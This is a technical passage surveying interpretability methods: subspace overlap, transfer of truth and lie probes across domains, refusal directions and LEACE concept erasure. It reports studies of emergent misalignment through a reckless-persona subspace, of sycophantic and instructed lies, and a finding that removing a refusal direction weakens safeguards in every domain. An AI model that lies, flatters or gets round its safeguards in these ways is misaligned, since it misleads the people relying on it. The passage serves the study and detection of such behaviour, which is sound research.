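| Class or domain means | Yes | How the classes or domains differ on average |
| Differences within matched pairs | Usually not | The average shift between classes, then variations on it |
| Mean differences, one per domain | Not if the aim is to find what domains share | The largest shifts, shared or not |

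Raw activations need centring because their overall mean can be large, and the first component would otherwise mostly point towards it.

Taking the mean of each class removes most of the variation within classes. With m classes, the centred means have at most m − 1 components, and with two classes the only component is the mean difference. PCA on class means therefore extends the mean difference to concepts with more than two values. An uncentred SVD of all pairwise differences between class means gives the same directions, because the sum of (μᵢ − μⱼ)(μᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ over all pairs is m times the sum of (μᵢ − μ̄)(μᵢ − μ̄)ᵀ over the classes, where μ̄ is the average of the means.

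Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, computed class means for six emotions and subtracted the average of the six from each. From the resulting vectors, they removed the leading principal components of activations on neutral inputs that together explain half of those activations' variance. The first principal component of the remaining vectors explains 30–46% of their variance, and the first two explain 55–75%. Six centred vectors have at most five components, so an even spread would put 40% of the variance in the first two. The first component also correlates with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is.

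If the rows are domain means instead, the components describe how geography sentences differ from arithmetic ones. They are useful for erasing the domain label, but they don't describe how true sentences differ from false ones.

Centring the differences between matched pairs subtracts their mean, which can be the shift the researcher wants to find. Suppose two true-minus-false differences are (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their mean is (2, 0), and without centring the first component is (1, 0), the direction in which truth shifts both pairs. Centring leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first component becomes (0, 1), which describes only how the two differences differ from each other.

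The same thing happens when each row is the mean difference for one domain. In the invented three-domain example, the rows were (1, 3, 0) for geography, (1, 2, 0) for arithmetic and (1, 0, 4) for flattery, and only the first coordinate was domain-general. Centring subtracts the mean, (1, 1.67, 1.33), from each row, so the first coordinate becomes zero in every row and no principal component can recover it.

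Skipping the centring step keeps the shared part but doesn't isolate it. The first uncentred component is about (0.36, 0.38, 0.85). All three domains have positive scores along it, so it counts as domain-general, but it consists mostly of the flattery coordinate because flattery has the longest row. Scaling every row to length 1 would stop one domain from dominating, but the analysis would still rank directions by size rather than by how many domains share them.

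The mean that centring removes can matter as much as the components. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of locating concepts with many values, such as animals or countries. They drew random points from each subspace, blended them into a model's activations, and scored the output from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept fluently, on task and with variety. Subspaces scored higher when placed at the concept's mean activation than at the origin. In Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, points scattered around the mean in random directions scored 1.39, against 1.59 for the best subspace and 1.04 for a single mean-difference direction. The random points did much worse in the three larger models, so the components mattered there too.

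### How many components to keep

A common rule is to keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance. This summarises the rows reasonably well, but a component that explains little variance can still represent the concept. In the uncentred three-domain example, two components account for 99.8% of the total squared length. A 99% rule would therefore discard the third, about (0.91, −0.35, −0.23), even though it is the component closest to the coordinate that all three domains share.

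One can instead choose k by performance on held-out data, or fix it in advance and check that other values give similar results. Appapogu and colleagues tried up to 16 components, and scores changed little. Comparisons between two subspaces should use the same k for both and include a random subspace of dimension k as a control, because larger subspaces overlap more by chance.

### Measuring overlap

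Let P_A = U_A U_Aᵀ and P_B = U_B U_Bᵀ be the orthogonal projections onto two k-dimensional subspaces. Their overlap is

overlap(A, B) = tr(P_A P_B)/k,

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For two single directions it is the squared cosine, so a cosine of 0.5 gives an overlap of 0.25. For larger k it is the average squared cosine of the *principal angles*, which we find by taking the smallest angle between a vector in A and a vector in B, then the smallest among vectors perpendicular to those two, and so on.

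To find the chance level, hold A fixed and let B point in a uniformly random orientation. No direction is special, so the average of P_B must be a multiple of the identity matrix, cI. Every P_B has trace k and the identity has trace d, so c = k/d. The average of tr(P_A P_B) is then (k/d) × tr(P_A) = k²/d, and dividing by k gives

expected overlap = k/d.

Two random planes in three dimensions thus have an average overlap of 2/3, since they always share a line. For two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space, the average is only 4/5,120, or 0.00078.

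Unrelated subspaces can easily exceed this chance level because it is calculated for subspaces that could point in any direction, whereas subspaces fitted to activations tend to lie where activations vary. If activations effectively filled only 100 dimensions, two unrelated four-dimensional subspaces would have an overlap of about 0.04, fifty times the calculated chance level.

### A persona subspace shared by four domains

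*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) measured how much persona representations overlap between domains. Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Nadaf looked for a representation of a reckless speaker that exists before any such training and is common to medicine, finance, sports and code. The model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, whose activations have 5,120 entries.

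Each domain had 12 user prompts. The model first answered each prompt under a neutral instruction. It then processed that answer twice, once after an instruction describing "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once after an instruction describing a cautious, helpful writer. Because the answer's tokens were identical both times, any difference in activations could come only from the instruction.

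Nadaf averaged the activations over the answer at each of 24 middle layers and subtracted the cautious average from the reckless one. This gave 12 × 24 = 288 rows per domain. The top four singular vectors of those rows formed the domain's persona subspace, a rank chosen before the run. Nadaf did not centre the rows, so they keep the average shift from cautious to reckless.

The mean overlap across the six pairs of domains was 0.513, or 657 times the chance level of 0.00078. It ranged from 0.479 for medicine and code to 0.545 for finance and sports. The overlap is large even against the stricter chance level of 0.04. An overlap of about 0.5 could mean that all four principal angles are about 45 degrees, or that two directions coincide almost exactly while the other two are unrelated.

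Nadaf ran the same procedure on two controls. The style control contrasted 12 pairs of writing styles, such as formal and casual, and the topic control contrasted 12 pairs of subject framings.

| Contrast | Mean overlap between its own four domains | Overlap of its core with the persona core |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.513 | – |
| Style | 0.801 | 0.182 |
| Topic | 0.455 | 0.097 |

Style is shared across domains even more than persona is, so high overlap is not unique to personas. Nadaf explains that formal writing looks much the same in medicine and in code. To test whether the persona subspace is just a style subspace, Nadaf combined the four domain subspaces of each contrast into an eight-dimensional core and compared the cores (last column of the table). About 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core, and 90% lies outside the topic core. Both overlaps are below the limit of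 0.30 that Nadaf set in advance.

The cross-overlap of 0.182 is also more than a hundred times its own nominal chance level of 8/5,120. Because even two different contrasts can exceed chance by this much, the controls are much more informative than the factor of 657. The persona instructions also share a carrier sentence and differ only in the description of the writer, which may explain some of the overlap between domains.

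The persona core captures 89% to 94% of each domain's subspace. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the core contains eight of the at most sixteen directions that the four subspaces supply. It would therefore capture an average of 50% even if the subspaces were all at right angles to one another.

### Language: two ways to build a subspace

Language identity is a case where PCA on raw activations does find much of the concept. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics problems translated into eleven languages, using four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built subspaces in two ways:

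- The *mean-based* method averages the activations for each language and applies an SVD to the eleven means after subtracting a shared anchor. This allows at most ten components.
- The *within-problem* method subtracts, for each problem, the average over its eleven translations. It scales the remainders to length 1 and applies PCA to all of them, which allows more than ten components.

The subtraction in the second method removes the problem's content and keeps the differences between languages, so it avoids the drawback of centring true-minus-false differences.

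Punglia and colleagues subtracted a problem's activation in one language from its activation in another and measured *capture*, the share of this translation difference's squared length that lies inside the subspace. The chance level is also k/d. On a second set of problems, at the middle layers where capture was lowest, ten mean-based components captured 24–45% and ten within-problem components captured 30–46%. Ten components of the raw activations, fitted without language labels, captured more than the mean-based ones in two of the four models. Language evidently produces much more variance than truth does, which is expected because changing the language changes nearly every token.

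The two constructions also have nearly identical profiles across layers, with correlations of 0.99 or above, so both capture more at the same depths. They could still contain different directions, and checking this would require measuring the overlap between the two subspaces.

Neither subspace holds all the information about language. After Punglia and colleagues projected out either one, newly trained probes still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. They fitted the subspaces on one set of problems and trained the probes on another, so some of the remaining information may be specific to the second set. Still, more than half of the translation difference in the second set lay outside ten components. On held-out problems from the first set, 10 within-problem components captured 48% of the difference in one model and 100 captured 74%, while 100 random directions captured 2.8%.

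### Hierarchy: similar structure in different subspaces

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, found the opposite pattern to the persona study. They examined how four models represent hierarchies, such as Japan within Eastern Asia within Asia, in five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each domain and level, they estimated a linear map from the activation for a child ("Osaka") to the representation of its parent ("Japan"). The SVD of that map gives the input directions it depends on most. Decoding and steering worked best with about 150 to 250 dimensions, in activations with roughly 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions.

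These subspaces consistently overlapped less across domains than within a domain, but the concepts inside them were arranged similarly. Sakata and colleagues used a method from topology to compare the shapes of the clouds of concept vectors. It tracks how points join into clusters and loops as the distance allowed between neighbours grows, and it doesn't depend on a cloud's position or orientation. The mean distance between the shapes was 1.88 for two hierarchical domains, and 4.87 for a hierarchical domain and a set of nouns from ordinary text. The noun vectors came directly from activations while the concept vectors came through the learned maps, so this difference in processing may explain part of the gap.

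Two subspaces can have low overlap even when the points in them form similar shapes. For example, in four dimensions, we can draw a triangle using the first two coordinates and an identical triangle using the last two. The planes containing these triangles have an overlap of 0. A network could therefore organise a concept in the same way in every domain without having a single direction that works in all of them.

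### Why overlap is not evidence of shared use

Two domains can have identical subspaces and still encode a concept differently. If geography and arithmetic encode truth in opposite directions, as in an earlier example, the overlap is 1 but the probe doesn't transfer. The domains could also share a plane where truth follows one axis in geography and the other in arithmetic, with unrelated variation along the remaining axis in each. The overlap would again be 1, but the geography probe could be at chance on arithmetic.

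Directions that transfer between domains may have no effect on the model's answers. Sakata and colleagues found that maps fitted in one domain often identified the right parents in another. But when the researchers used those maps to change the model's answer, for example from "India" to "Japan", they succeeded far less often outside the original domain, and almost never for some pairs of domains.

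Nadaf makes the same point about overlap and separately tested whether the model uses persona subspaces, which were fitted at three individual layers. Projecting them out throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out random subspaces of the same rank left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model raised misalignment from zero to as much as 45.4%. These results are good evidence that the model uses the subspace, but the projection also eliminated the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach, so it may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. Projecting the subspace out after fine-tuning removed only about a third of the misalignment.

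Low overlap doesn't rule out shared use either. For the same emotion in the same model, Xing and colleagues found cosines of only 0.15 to 0.31 between vectors derived from stories and from pictures, an overlap of at most 0.1. Yet adding either kind of vector while the model processed photographs of faces shifted its reading of the face towards the chosen emotion by a similar amount.

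## Testing whether a direction carries over to other domains

The direct test of whether a direction carries over is to fit it in one domain and try it in another. With several domains, the results form a *transfer matrix*. The test is needed even when the domains' subspaces overlap, because overlap doesn't guarantee that a direction works in both.

### The transfer matrix

1. Fix the layer, tokens, fitting method and penalty in advance, and split each domain into training and test examples.
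2. Fit a probe on each domain's training examples.
3. Use every probe to score every domain's test examples. Record the AUROCs in a table with one row per training domain and one column per test domain.
4. Fit a *joint probe* on equal numbers of training examples from all the domains, and test it on each domain.
5. For each domain in turn, fit a probe on all the others and test it on the domain left out.

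The invented three-domain example shows how to read the table. The mean differences were (1, 3, 0) for geography, (1, 2, 0) for arithmetic and (1, 0, 4) for flattery, with a spread of 1 in every coordinate. For normally distributed data, a probe w has an AUROC of Φ(w·δ / (√2‖w‖)) in a domain with mean difference δ. Using each domain's mean difference as its probe gives:

| Trained on | Geography | Arithmetic | Flattery |
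|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Flattery | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

Each entry should be compared with the diagonal entry in its column, which is the score of the test domain's own probe. The arithmetic probe does better on geography than on arithmetic, but only because the geography classes are further apart. A low entry is weak evidence of poor transfer if the test domain's own probe also does badly.

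Probes can transfer better from one domain to another than the reverse, so it matters to test both ways. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared models' refusals of questions they can't answer with their refusals of unsafe requests. Each of its 213 prompt sets contained an unanswerable question, an unsafe request, and a near-identical version of each that the model should answer. Across six models, probes trained on safety refusals had an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.86 on knowledge refusals, but probes trained on knowledge refusals had an accuracy of only 0.58 to 0.63 on safety refusals.

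Part of this gap arises because safety refusals are harder to detect, even for probes trained on them. Those probes reach an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.86, compared with 0.95 to 0.96 for probes trained and tested on knowledge refusals. Relative to these within-domain scores, accuracy drops by 0.09 to 0.16 when probes transfer to knowledge refusals and by 0.20 to 0.27 when they transfer to safety refusals, so the asymmetry is real but smaller than it first appears. Some of it could also come from the threshold, since a threshold that suits one kind of refusal may be wrong for the other. AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a single threshold.

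Kutluozen and colleagues dealt with such shifts in their vision experiments by subtracting each visual style's mean activation, so that only the direction had to carry over. They also ran the transfer test on a network with random weights. For animal positions, the correlation between predicted and true values across styles was 0.68 to 0.84 in the trained network and near zero in the random one.

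*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) introduces another useful baseline, the "transfer floor", which is the score of a text-only classifier trained in one domain and applied unchanged in another. The floor is 0.50 when the classifier is trained on Marks and Tegmark's affirmative and negated city statements and tested on their negated Spanish-translation statements. The published probes reached 0.96 and 0.99 in two Llama-2 models, so wording does not explain that transfer. On another pair of datasets, one text-only classifier scored 0.35, well below chance, because it had memorised pairs of cities and countries from the affirmative statements, and the negated statements repeat every pair with the label flipped.

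### When the AUROC falls well below 0.5

A direction with an AUROC of 0.1 in a new domain has carried over with its sign reversed, so flipping it gives an AUROC of 0.9. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves a simple version of this for mean differences. A transferred probe's separation is proportional to the cosine between the two domains' mean differences, so the probe points the wrong way when the cosine is negative.

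Negation is the clearest case of a direction failing to carry over. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind, so a test using only affirmative statements would have given no reason to avoid layer 4. On negated statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, while those from the middle layers worked well.

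An earlier proposal helps explain the change. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) described a two-dimensional truth subspace. Along a general direction t_G, truth shifts the activations the same way whether or not the sentence contains "not". Along a polarity direction t_P, "not" reverses the shift. The mean difference is then t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and t_G − t_P for negated ones. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the dot product of the two mean differences is

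(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖².

A probe trained on affirmative statements therefore reverses true and false on negated statements when its polarity component is longer than its general component, performs at chance when the two are equal, and transfers when the general component is longer. Poulis and colleagues found roughly this sequence. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 0.33, and in later layers the general direction explained more. They conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a transitional stage in the model's processing. That seems right for this model, though their criticism does not undermine the general direction itself.

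Inversion can also come from the labels. In the expectation-inverted set of Ying and colleagues, the model is told to play a dishonest person, so a true statement counts as a lie. A probe trained on this set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary truth types. With the training set relabeled by literal truth, the same probe scores 0.72, which is moderate transfer. Probes trained on the truth types scored roughly 0.55 on the inverted set, whereas a pure detector of literal truth would score near 0. The role-play instruction therefore seems to change how the model represents the statements. Ying and colleagues cite a related finding by Long and colleagues (2025) that when a model was told to deceive, probes followed the output it had been told to give.

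Averaging AUROC across domains can hide these differences. A probe with AUROCs of 0.9 in one domain and 0.1 in another averages 0.5, the same as a probe that performs at chance in both. Users of a lie detector also can't simply flip its sign when needed, because they need labelled examples from the new domain to discover that it inverts there.

### The dispute over a universal truth direction

Probes trained on a single dataset had generalised poorly, so Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, such as question answering and summarisation. They held out three kinds of task, with eight datasets in total, for testing. The table gives average accuracies on these eight for LLaMA-2-7B-chat.

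| Training data | Logistic regression | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from the other 14 kinds of task | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| Those, plus the other datasets of the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| All datasets, including the test dataset | 79.1% | 71.6% |

With logistic regression, the TruthfulQA probe was 82.3% accurate on TruthfulQA itself but less accurate on other datasets. Training on diverse data recovered much of that loss, and Liu and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that a universal hyperplane exists. Asking the model directly whether each answer was correct gave 64.8% accuracy in the cross-task setting, so the probes did only modestly better. In Mistral-7B, the mean-difference probe reached 77.1%.

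More than half of the remaining ten-point gap between the second and fourth rows comes from the two summarisation datasets. Logistic regression gained 26 and 15 points on these from training on the test dataset, compared with about 3 points on two of the question-answering datasets. GPT-4-turbo wrote the false versions for many of the text-generation datasets, so some of the extra accuracy on summaries may come from detecting machine-written text.

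Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct answer questions from seven datasets and labelled each activation by whether the model's answer was correct. Probes trained on these labels transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly failed to transfer between those sets and biology questions or mathematics problems. Most cosine similarities between the probes' directions were below 0.5. Results were similar for other layers, tokens and models.

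"Orthogonal" is too strong, since cosines of 0.2 or 0.4 are far from zero for vectors with 3,584 entries. The direct measurements of transfer are stronger evidence. Training on six tasks and testing on the seventh also substantially reduced performance. A more flexible classifier, which routed each activation among 16 small neural networks, did no better than a linear probe.

Separate clusters of activations for each task show only that the domain label can be decoded. In the earlier square of geography and arithmetic statements, the domains were completely separate and the probe still transferred perfectly. Separate clusters are therefore not enough to explain a failure to transfer, although Azizian and colleagues suggest they are the cause.

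Poulis and colleagues varied difficulty instead of subject. Their factual tasks range from single statements about cities to statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. A layer-25 probe trained on one-step calculations transferred better to the simpler city statements, where it scored 0.96, than to two-step calculations, where its performance degraded significantly.

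Some of these failures reflect a limit on any probe's score, because the model may not work out the answer at all. With one prompt, even the three-step arithmetic probe scored only 0.59 on its own task. Poulis and colleagues also acknowledge that sentence length is a confound, since longer calculations make longer sentences. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement also changed the fitted direction, making it almost perpendicular to the one fitted without the question.

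Ying and colleagues tested whether probes transfer across different kinds of truth and different kinds of lie. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes for definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth all transferred well to one another. For example, the definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. But these probes were near chance on sycophantic lies, and the sycophancy probe had an AUROC of only 0.60 on definitional statements. A probe trained on all the domains worked well on every one, about as well as the best single-domain probe.

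Changing only the subject matter is a much easier test. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer of a lie probe between geography, science and history in a small Qwen model, using 12 facts per subject and a single format. This is consistent with what Ying and colleagues found among the ordinary truth types, but it provides little evidence about flattery.

The studies also disagree because they don't all label the same thing. Ying and colleagues mostly gave the model ready-made true and false claims, while Azizian and colleagues labeled whether the model's own answers were correct. A model that confidently gives a wrong answer may represent it as true, so a probe for correctness has to rely partly on signs of uncertainty. Those signs could easily differ between a biology question and a calculation. The difference in labels can't be the whole explanation, because *Probing the Geometry of Truth*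 reports that probes trained on simple statements carry over to question answering. It also reports that some models have no consistent truth direction and that more capable models have stronger ones.

### Why a joint probe is weak evidence of sharing

Azizian and colleagues and Ying and colleagues both found that pairwise transfer between domains often fails, while a joint probe does fairly well. Ying and colleagues inferred that a domain-general direction exists and that single-domain probes fail to find it. Azizian and colleagues instead inferred that the domains' directions are orthogonal, because the joint probe performed about as well as the sum of the separately trained probes.

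The first inference can fail when two domains share no structure. Let the mean differences be δ_A = (2, 0) and δ_B = (0, 2), with normally distributed noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. Each domain's own probe has an AUROC of 0.92 in that domain and 0.50 in the other. In both domains, the direction (1, 1) has a gap of 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. This direction is domain-general by the definition used so far, but it is only the sum of two domain-specific directions.

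A direction like this exists whenever the mean differences are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Put the m mean differences in the rows of a matrix D. Linear independence means that DDᵀ has an inverse, so we can define

w = Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹**1**,

where **1** is a column of m ones. Then Dw = **1**, so w·δ = 1 in every domain, and w puts the true mean above the false mean in all of them. Seven mean differences estimated from 8,192-entry activations will practically always be linearly independent. The existence of such a direction is therefore almost guaranteed, whatever the network has learned.

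The direction may separate the classes poorly. For example, if δ_A = (2, 0) and δ_B = (−2, 0.2), which point almost opposite ways, the formula gives w = (0.5, 10). Along w, the class means are only 0.1 standard deviations apart in each domain, for an AUROC of 0.53. A high joint AUROC therefore rules out strong conflict between the domains.

A joint probe can work well even when the domains share no direction, especially if the separate probes are nearly perfect. Suppose the five truth types share one direction, flattery has another at right angles to it, and each direction has an AUROC of 0.99 on its own domain, which corresponds to a gap of 3.3 standard deviations between the class means. The equal-weight sum of the two directions has a gap of 3.3/√2 ≈ 2.3 on all six types, which still gives an AUROC of 0.95. The joint probe in Ying and colleagues' experiment could therefore work well on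 flattery even if flattery had nothing in common with the other types. Their claim holds under their definition of truth directions, which depends only on what the directions encode, but it is weaker than the claim that the network represents flattery and factual falsehood in the same way.

The second inference also has a gap. Azizian and colleagues argue that adding overlapping probes would cause destructive interference, but this happens when the probes point in opposing directions. Probes with positive cosines reinforce each other when added, so the sum could succeed whether the probes share some structure or none.

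Leaving a domain out of training is the stronger test, because the probe can't learn a direction specific to that domain. If a third domain has δ_C = (0, 0, 2), a probe using the direction (1, 1, 0) from domains A and B performs at chance on C. A probe trained on A and B could do well on C only if C shared something with A or B, which might be a confound.

A poor result is harder to interpret. Suppose each domain's mean difference is the sum of a shared shift of length 1 and a domain-specific shift of length 3. All these shifts are at right angles to each other, and the noise variance is 1. Averaging the mean differences of m domains keeps the shared part at length 1 and shrinks the combined specific parts to length 3/√m. The gap in a left-out domain is then 1/√(1 + 9/m).

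| Training domains | AUROC in the left-out domain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.66 |
| 40 | 0.74 |
| No limit | 0.76 |

A probe trained on the left-out domain itself would score 0.99. With one or five training domains, the shared part is present but mostly masked by the domain-specific parts. More examples from the same domains don't help, because the domain-specific parts are not sampling noise. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that training on more kinds of task generally improved accuracy on unseen tasks, while 10 examples per dataset did about as well as 800.

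Azizian and colleagues addressed this difficulty by using labelled data from the target task to choose the best weighted sum of the six probes from the other tasks. This method is much more likely than an ordinary left-out test to detect shared structure, because a good weighting can recover a shared component from the six probes. The weighted sum still performed worse than the target task's own probe, so part of the useful signal lay outside the other tasks' directions.

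Leaving out geography while keeping arithmetic would mainly test the intermediate direction that the two share in the invented example. The test should therefore leave out whole groups of related domains together, as Liu and colleagues did with their three kinds of task.

### Base models and chat models

Ying and colleagues come closest to a left-out test in their comparison of base and chat models. A *base model* is trained only to predict text, while a *chat model* is trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. They trained probes on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional sets together and tested the probes on sycophantic lies.

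| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

For normally distributed scores, the gap between honest and sycophantic responses falls from 0.9 standard deviations to 0.4 in the larger model. The fitted directions for sycophancy and for the other truth types were also closer together in the base models. This difference also appeared in the Qwen models, but only with a heavier penalty.

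Ying and colleagues conclude that chat training makes models represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of falsehood, and suggest that this might explain why chat models flatter users more. The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison between base and chat models may not be like for like. The sycophancy label depends on the answer a model gives without pressure, so if each model is judged by its own answers, the two datasets may contain different lies. The suggested explanation is much more speculative. A factual-truth probe's failure to detect flattery doesn't show that the difference in representation causes the flattery, since both could be side effects of training on what users prefer.

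The base-model result is also only weak evidence for a universal direction. Even in the base model, a detector trained on four kinds of truth identified sycophancy with an AUROC of only 0.74, far below that of a detector trained on sycophancy itself.

### Ordinary and Mahalanobis cosine

Researchers often try to explain transfer by comparing the probes' directions, for example with the ordinary cosine, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). Azizian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.59 between the ordinary cosine and how well a probe transferred, which corresponds to an R² of 0.35. In Ying and colleagues' data, the ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs with excellent transfer. They used the *Mahalanobis cosine* instead:

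cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where Σ is the covariance of all the data in the test domain.

The ordinary cosine and the Mahalanobis cosine can have opposite signs. Let Σ have the rows (100, 0) and (0, 1), and let a = (1, 5) and b = (1, −5). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 25)/26 ≈ −0.92, so the directions look almost opposite. The Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 25)/(100 + 25) = 0.60. The probes give the second coordinate opposite weights, but the first coordinate has ten times the standard deviation, so it affects the scores more even though its weight is only 1.

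The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores, a·h and b·h, over the test data, because the covariance of the scores is aᵀΣb and their variances are aᵀΣa and bᵀΣb. In the example, the correlation is 0.60, so the two probes tend to rank activations similarly even though their ordinary cosine is −0.92.

Ying and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis cosine predicted the AUROC of transferred probes with an R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising given that the Mahalanobis cosine measures the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and those of the test domain's own probe, which separates the classes almost perfectly. A transferred probe that gives nearly the same scores will also separate them well.

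Ying and colleagues left the theoretical explanation for the straight-line relationship to future work, but for Fisher's discriminant most of it follows from the formula. Suppose the test domain's own probe is b = Σ⁻¹δ, which points the same way as Σ_W⁻¹δ. Substituting it gives

cos_Σ(a, b) = [a·δ / √(aᵀΣa)] / √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

The numerator is the gap that the transferred probe a achieves, in units of the overall standard deviation of its scores. The denominator is the gap for b in the same units, which is the largest possible. If the classes are normal with equal covariance and b has an AUROC of 0.99, Mahalanobis cosines of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 give AUROCs of 0.62, 0.75 and 0.88 for a. The AUROC therefore rises almost linearly from 0.50 at a cosine of 0 to 0.99 at a cosine of 1. Ying and colleagues mainly used logistic regression, so the identity is only approximate for their real data. But all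 their own-domain AUROCs were above 0.95, so the different domains fall on roughly the same line.

They also confirmed the relationship in simulations with five data distributions, where R² was at least 0.957 for the Mahalanobis cosine and at most 0.553 for the ordinary one. Those simulations trained the in-domain probe with Fisher's discriminant, so a close fit was expected for the normal distributions, and the fit for heavy-tailed and skewed data is more informative.

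Computing the Mahalanobis cosine requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the test domain. Anyone who has those examples can measure the transferred AUROC directly. The measure is therefore useful for explaining why a probe transfers, but we can't use it to predict whether a lie detector will catch an unforeseen kind of lie. Unlike the ordinary cosine, it can change when the training and test domains are swapped, because it uses the test domain's covariance.

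### Refusal as a contrasting case

Refusal directions seem to vary less across domains than truth directions do. Tucker and Leon (2026), in *Domain-Specificity of Refusal Representations in Large Language Models*, compared refusal directions extracted from distinct knowledge domains. They conclude that the direction is universal, and warn that removing it would weaken a model's safeguards in every domain.

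In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found more than one refusal direction. They describe a small core of shared features and a long tail of features specific to a style or domain. Steering along the different directions mainly changed how the model refused, not whether it did.

Son and colleagues compared the mean-difference directions for knowledge refusals and safety refusals. At the layer where the two directions were most similar in each model, their cosine was 0.70 to 0.79. They also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the line halfway between the two, and describe the common component as dominant. The projections add no information because they follow from the cosine. For two directions of length 1 with cosine c, each projection is √((1 + c)/2), which gives 0.92 for c = 0.70 and 0.95 for c = 0.79. Even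 two directions at right angles would have projections of 0.71.

The cosine is still high compared with those between truth probes from different tasks. This is probably because refusals in different domains lead to similar outputs, such as an apology and an explanation, so the network has to represent them similarly at some point before it writes the reply. True statements about chemistry and honest answers to a mistaken professor share no such output.

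## Erasing a concept in one step with LEACE

A joint probe can work in every domain by adding together unrelated directions, so its success doesn't show whether the domains share anything. A more direct test is to erase the concept using data from one domain and measure the effect in another. The edit has to remove everything a linear probe could use to detect the concept and leave everything else nearly intact, because otherwise a poor result in the other domain might only reflect damage. Belrose and colleagues (2023) derived a formula for the smallest edit that removes all of this linear information in *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure).

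### The equal-means theorem

The method rests on a theorem about when linear classifiers fail. Write the label z as a column of k zeros and ones, with a one in the place of the correct class. If every class occurs, the following statements are equivalent:

- For every convex loss function, no linear classifier has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.
- Every class has the same mean activation.
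- Every entry of the activation has zero covariance with every entry of the label.

A loss function is convex if the loss at the average of two scores never exceeds the average of their losses. Squared error and the log loss that logistic regression minimises are both convex.

To prove that every linear classifier fails when the class means are equal, suppose that every class has mean μ, and take any classifier with scores Bh + b, where B is a matrix and b is a constant.

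1. Consider the examples of one class. Jensen's inequality, which extends the definition of convexity from two scores to any number, implies that their average loss is at least the loss at their average score. For example, true statements with scores of 1 and 3 have log losses of 0.31 and 0.05, which average 0.18, while the loss at the average score of 2 is 0.13.
2. The scores are linear, so the average score of the class is the score of its mean activation, Bμ + b.
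3. This is the same for every class. Replacing every score with Bμ + b therefore gives a classifier that ignores the activation and has no higher loss than the original.
4. The best constant guess does at least as well as that classifier.

The converse follows from the gradient of logistic regression. With two classes, the best constant guess assigns every example the probability p, the share of true examples. At this guess, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −p(1 − p)δ, which for balanced classes is the same −δ/4 as when fitting a probe. If the means differ, a small step along δ lowers the loss, so some linear classifier beats the constant.

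EleutherAI shows in a later post that the covariance between the activation and a label that is 1 for true and 0 for false is p(1 − p)δ. The covariance is therefore zero exactly when the two means are equal.

The theorem doesn't guarantee 50% accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose four true statements have activations 1, 1, 1 and −3 along one coordinate, and four false ones have −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both means are zero, and logistic regression gives the coordinate a weight of zero. A threshold at zero still labels six of the eight correctly, and the AUROC is 0.56. Results slightly above chance after successful erasure can come from skewed distributions like these.

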